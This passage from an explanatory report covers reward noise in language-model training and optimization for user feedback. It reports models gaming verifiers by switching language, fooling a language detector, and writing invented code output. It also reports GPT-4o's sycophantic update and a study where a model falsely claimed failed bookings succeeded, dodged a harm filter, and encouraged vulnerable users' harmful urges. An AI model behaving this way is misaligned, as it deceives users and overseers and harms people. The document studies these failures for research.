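A developer can look for the false negatives instead of rescaling the reward. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two large language models recheck 226,000 math answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had rejected. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the answers were correct. A manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. Most of the wrong rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

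These errors also left some groups of attempts with no training signal. Early in training, the rule-based verifier marked all eight attempts wrong on about 50% of the problems, while the language models did so on only 35%. So on about 15% of the problems, the policy had produced a correct answer at least once but learned nothing from it.

The remedy, TinyV, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the rejected answers and adds 6% to the training time. TinyV raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 58.6% to 68.7% on a benchmark of problems with hard-to-check answers. The average over four benchmarks rose less, from 51.8% to 54.5%, and accuracy on one of them fell slightly.

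In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine rechecking with correction. Their backward correction converts each reward into an unbiased estimate of the true one and requires both the false positive and false negative rates. Their forward correction reweights the policy's updates so that they point in the right direction on average, and requires only the false negative rate. A small language model estimates that rate during training by rechecking rejected answers, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. When the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over the uncorrected reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

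For a like button, the survey of silent users described earlier is the equivalent of rechecking. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that a modest sample, renewed as the policy changes, could be enough to estimate c. But Gupta and Joshi note that both corrections assume error rates that depend only on whether the answer is correct. When wrong reference answers followed the model's own typical mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. It would presumably also fail if the developer used one average false negative rate for answers A and B, whose rates are 98% and 95%.

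### Errors the policy can learn to avoid

Random errors are the equivalent of SCAR, since the verifier rejects every correct answer with the same probability. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors, which depend on a property of the answer. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B on sums with decimal numbers, where they could always calculate the correct result.

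In one experiment, the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and then learned the task almost as well as with a perfect verifier, though later. In a harsher test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

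In these cases the propensity varies by answer, and the policy moved toward the answers with the higher propensity. This did little damage to the measured goal, because a correct sum in Chinese is still correct, though a user who asked in English might consider it a worse answer. But if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy has no alternative to switch to, and Egashira and colleagues point out that it can't learn that subject at all.

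False positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at about 64%, compared with 86% with a clean verifier. When the word was "python", the model began writing code with invented output, and accuracy fell below 1%. These results depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded pattern and whether the pattern accompanied correct or incorrect answers. The overall error rate at the start of training did not predict them. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from their survey.

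Using the true verifier for one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had stopped improving, but the "python" run needed it for every second step. A developer who trains on likes could similarly alternate between the like score and verdicts from raters paid to judge every answer. This would probably help most if answers that attract likes are also fairly good.

### Where silent users differ from faulty verifiers

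The comparison holds for the arithmetic. In both cases, one-sided errors shrink the differences between answers and leave many groups without a signal, and the policy drifts toward whatever the errors don't affect. The two cases differ in several other ways.

Users fail to record approval far more often than most of these verifiers reject correct answers. A c of 5% means a false negative rate of 95%, while the random-noise experiments used rates up to about 50%. The main exception is the English test, where the policy could avoid nearly all the errors by changing language. Results at J = 0.7 or even 0.1 may therefore be too optimistic for J = 0.05.

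A verifier also scores the policy's new answers as training proceeds, whereas likes usually reach the policy through a reward model trained on an older policy's answers, so the reward model's errors can grow as the answers and α change. A rule-based verifier also tends to reject a given answer every time, while one user may like an answer that another does not respond to. Silence is therefore less systematic than a formatting error, if the developer has enough likes to average over.

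The most important difference between rewarding correct sums and rewarding likes is that the policy can influence the user's reaction, which is also the measurement. A correct sum stays correct however the model presents it, but a warmer tone or a shorter explanation can get more likes while making the answer less useful or changing what the user wants.

In November 2026, Xu, He and colleagues examined the opposite problem in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. A program that fails a public test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong, so their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less likely and treats accepted ones as unlabeled. On a set of programming contest problems, NOPO raised the share that Qwen3 4B solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 41.2% to 50.5%, while GRPO raised it to 43.8%.

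By the baseline argument, rewarding only the accepted answers gives the same expected update in simple policy gradient training as penalizing only the rejected ones. NOPO's gain therefore does not show that a developer should train on whichever label is reliable and drop the other. The gain probably comes from NOPO's other features. Its penalty fades once an answer is less likely than under the starting model, and it ignores groups in which every answer failed. Ignoring those groups would help little with thumbs-downs alone, because nearly every group would consist almost entirely of answers that drew no feedback and so counted as passing. The public tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs, whereas dissatisfied users report a far smaller share of bad answers.

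### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, shows what can happen when user feedback gets more influence over a deployed model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs data, better use of memory, and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

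Under the formula for π*, a modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than a candid one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on user feedback. With β = 0.05 and equal starting odds, the flattering answer gets 12% of the probability if only the main reward counts, and 83% if feedback has a weight of 30% and the main reward 70%. The two answers are equally likely when feedback has a weight of one-sixth. OpenAI has not published its own numbers.

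Before the update's release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The live comparison relied partly on thumbs data, the same kind of feedback used in training. A test like this can't show whether a model has become more helpful or only better at earning approval.

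The case is weaker evidence about silence. ChatGPT has one button for approval and another for disapproval, and OpenAI didn't explain in either statement how it treated responses that received no feedback. If users approved of the flattery when they pressed the approval button, then y was 1 and the feedback was accurate. Correcting for hidden approvals would have given OpenAI a better estimate of the approval rate, but it still shouldn't have been maximizing that rate alone.

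### Learning to elicit approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model will go to get positive feedback. They trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, the model learned to encourage the harmful urges that users described, because they rewarded it for doing so.

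The behavior emerged even when very few users rewarded it. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting vulnerable, and the conversations included hints about the users' character. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The formula for π* suggests why such a small share is enough. All the model's information about the user is in the prompt, and the best policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for answers to that prompt. A group's size therefore affects how much data the model has to learn from, but not what it eventually learns to do. Similarly, if the conversation identifies users who press the like button unusually often, the policy can learn to optimize for their likes in particular, and average satisfaction across all users would hardly change.

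The researchers made approval-seeking easy by designing simulated users who reward it in specific situations, so the experiment doesn't show how common such users are. Real users of Meta's chatbot did produce a milder version, in which the model trained for Love reactions said goodbye too often. A goodbye mainly raises e(x), so a developer who knew the propensities could correct for it. But a false booking confirmation raises p(x) itself, because a user who believes it is satisfied at that moment, and none of the four positions on silence addresses that problem.

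Other safeguards worked only in part. Williams and colleagues made standard safety data up to 75% of the training data, but this reduced the harmful behavior only a little. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the false booking confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the trained models.

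As a different safeguard, Han and colleagues suggest maximizing Love reactions only among responses that already score high for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. Cheerfulness could then no longer make up for unhelpfulness. In the example with answers A and B, a strict enough helpfulness threshold would rule out B despite its extra likes. Training would still reward the policy for finding answers that attract likes and that the helpfulness model overrates, much as the booking assistant found behavior that its filter let through.
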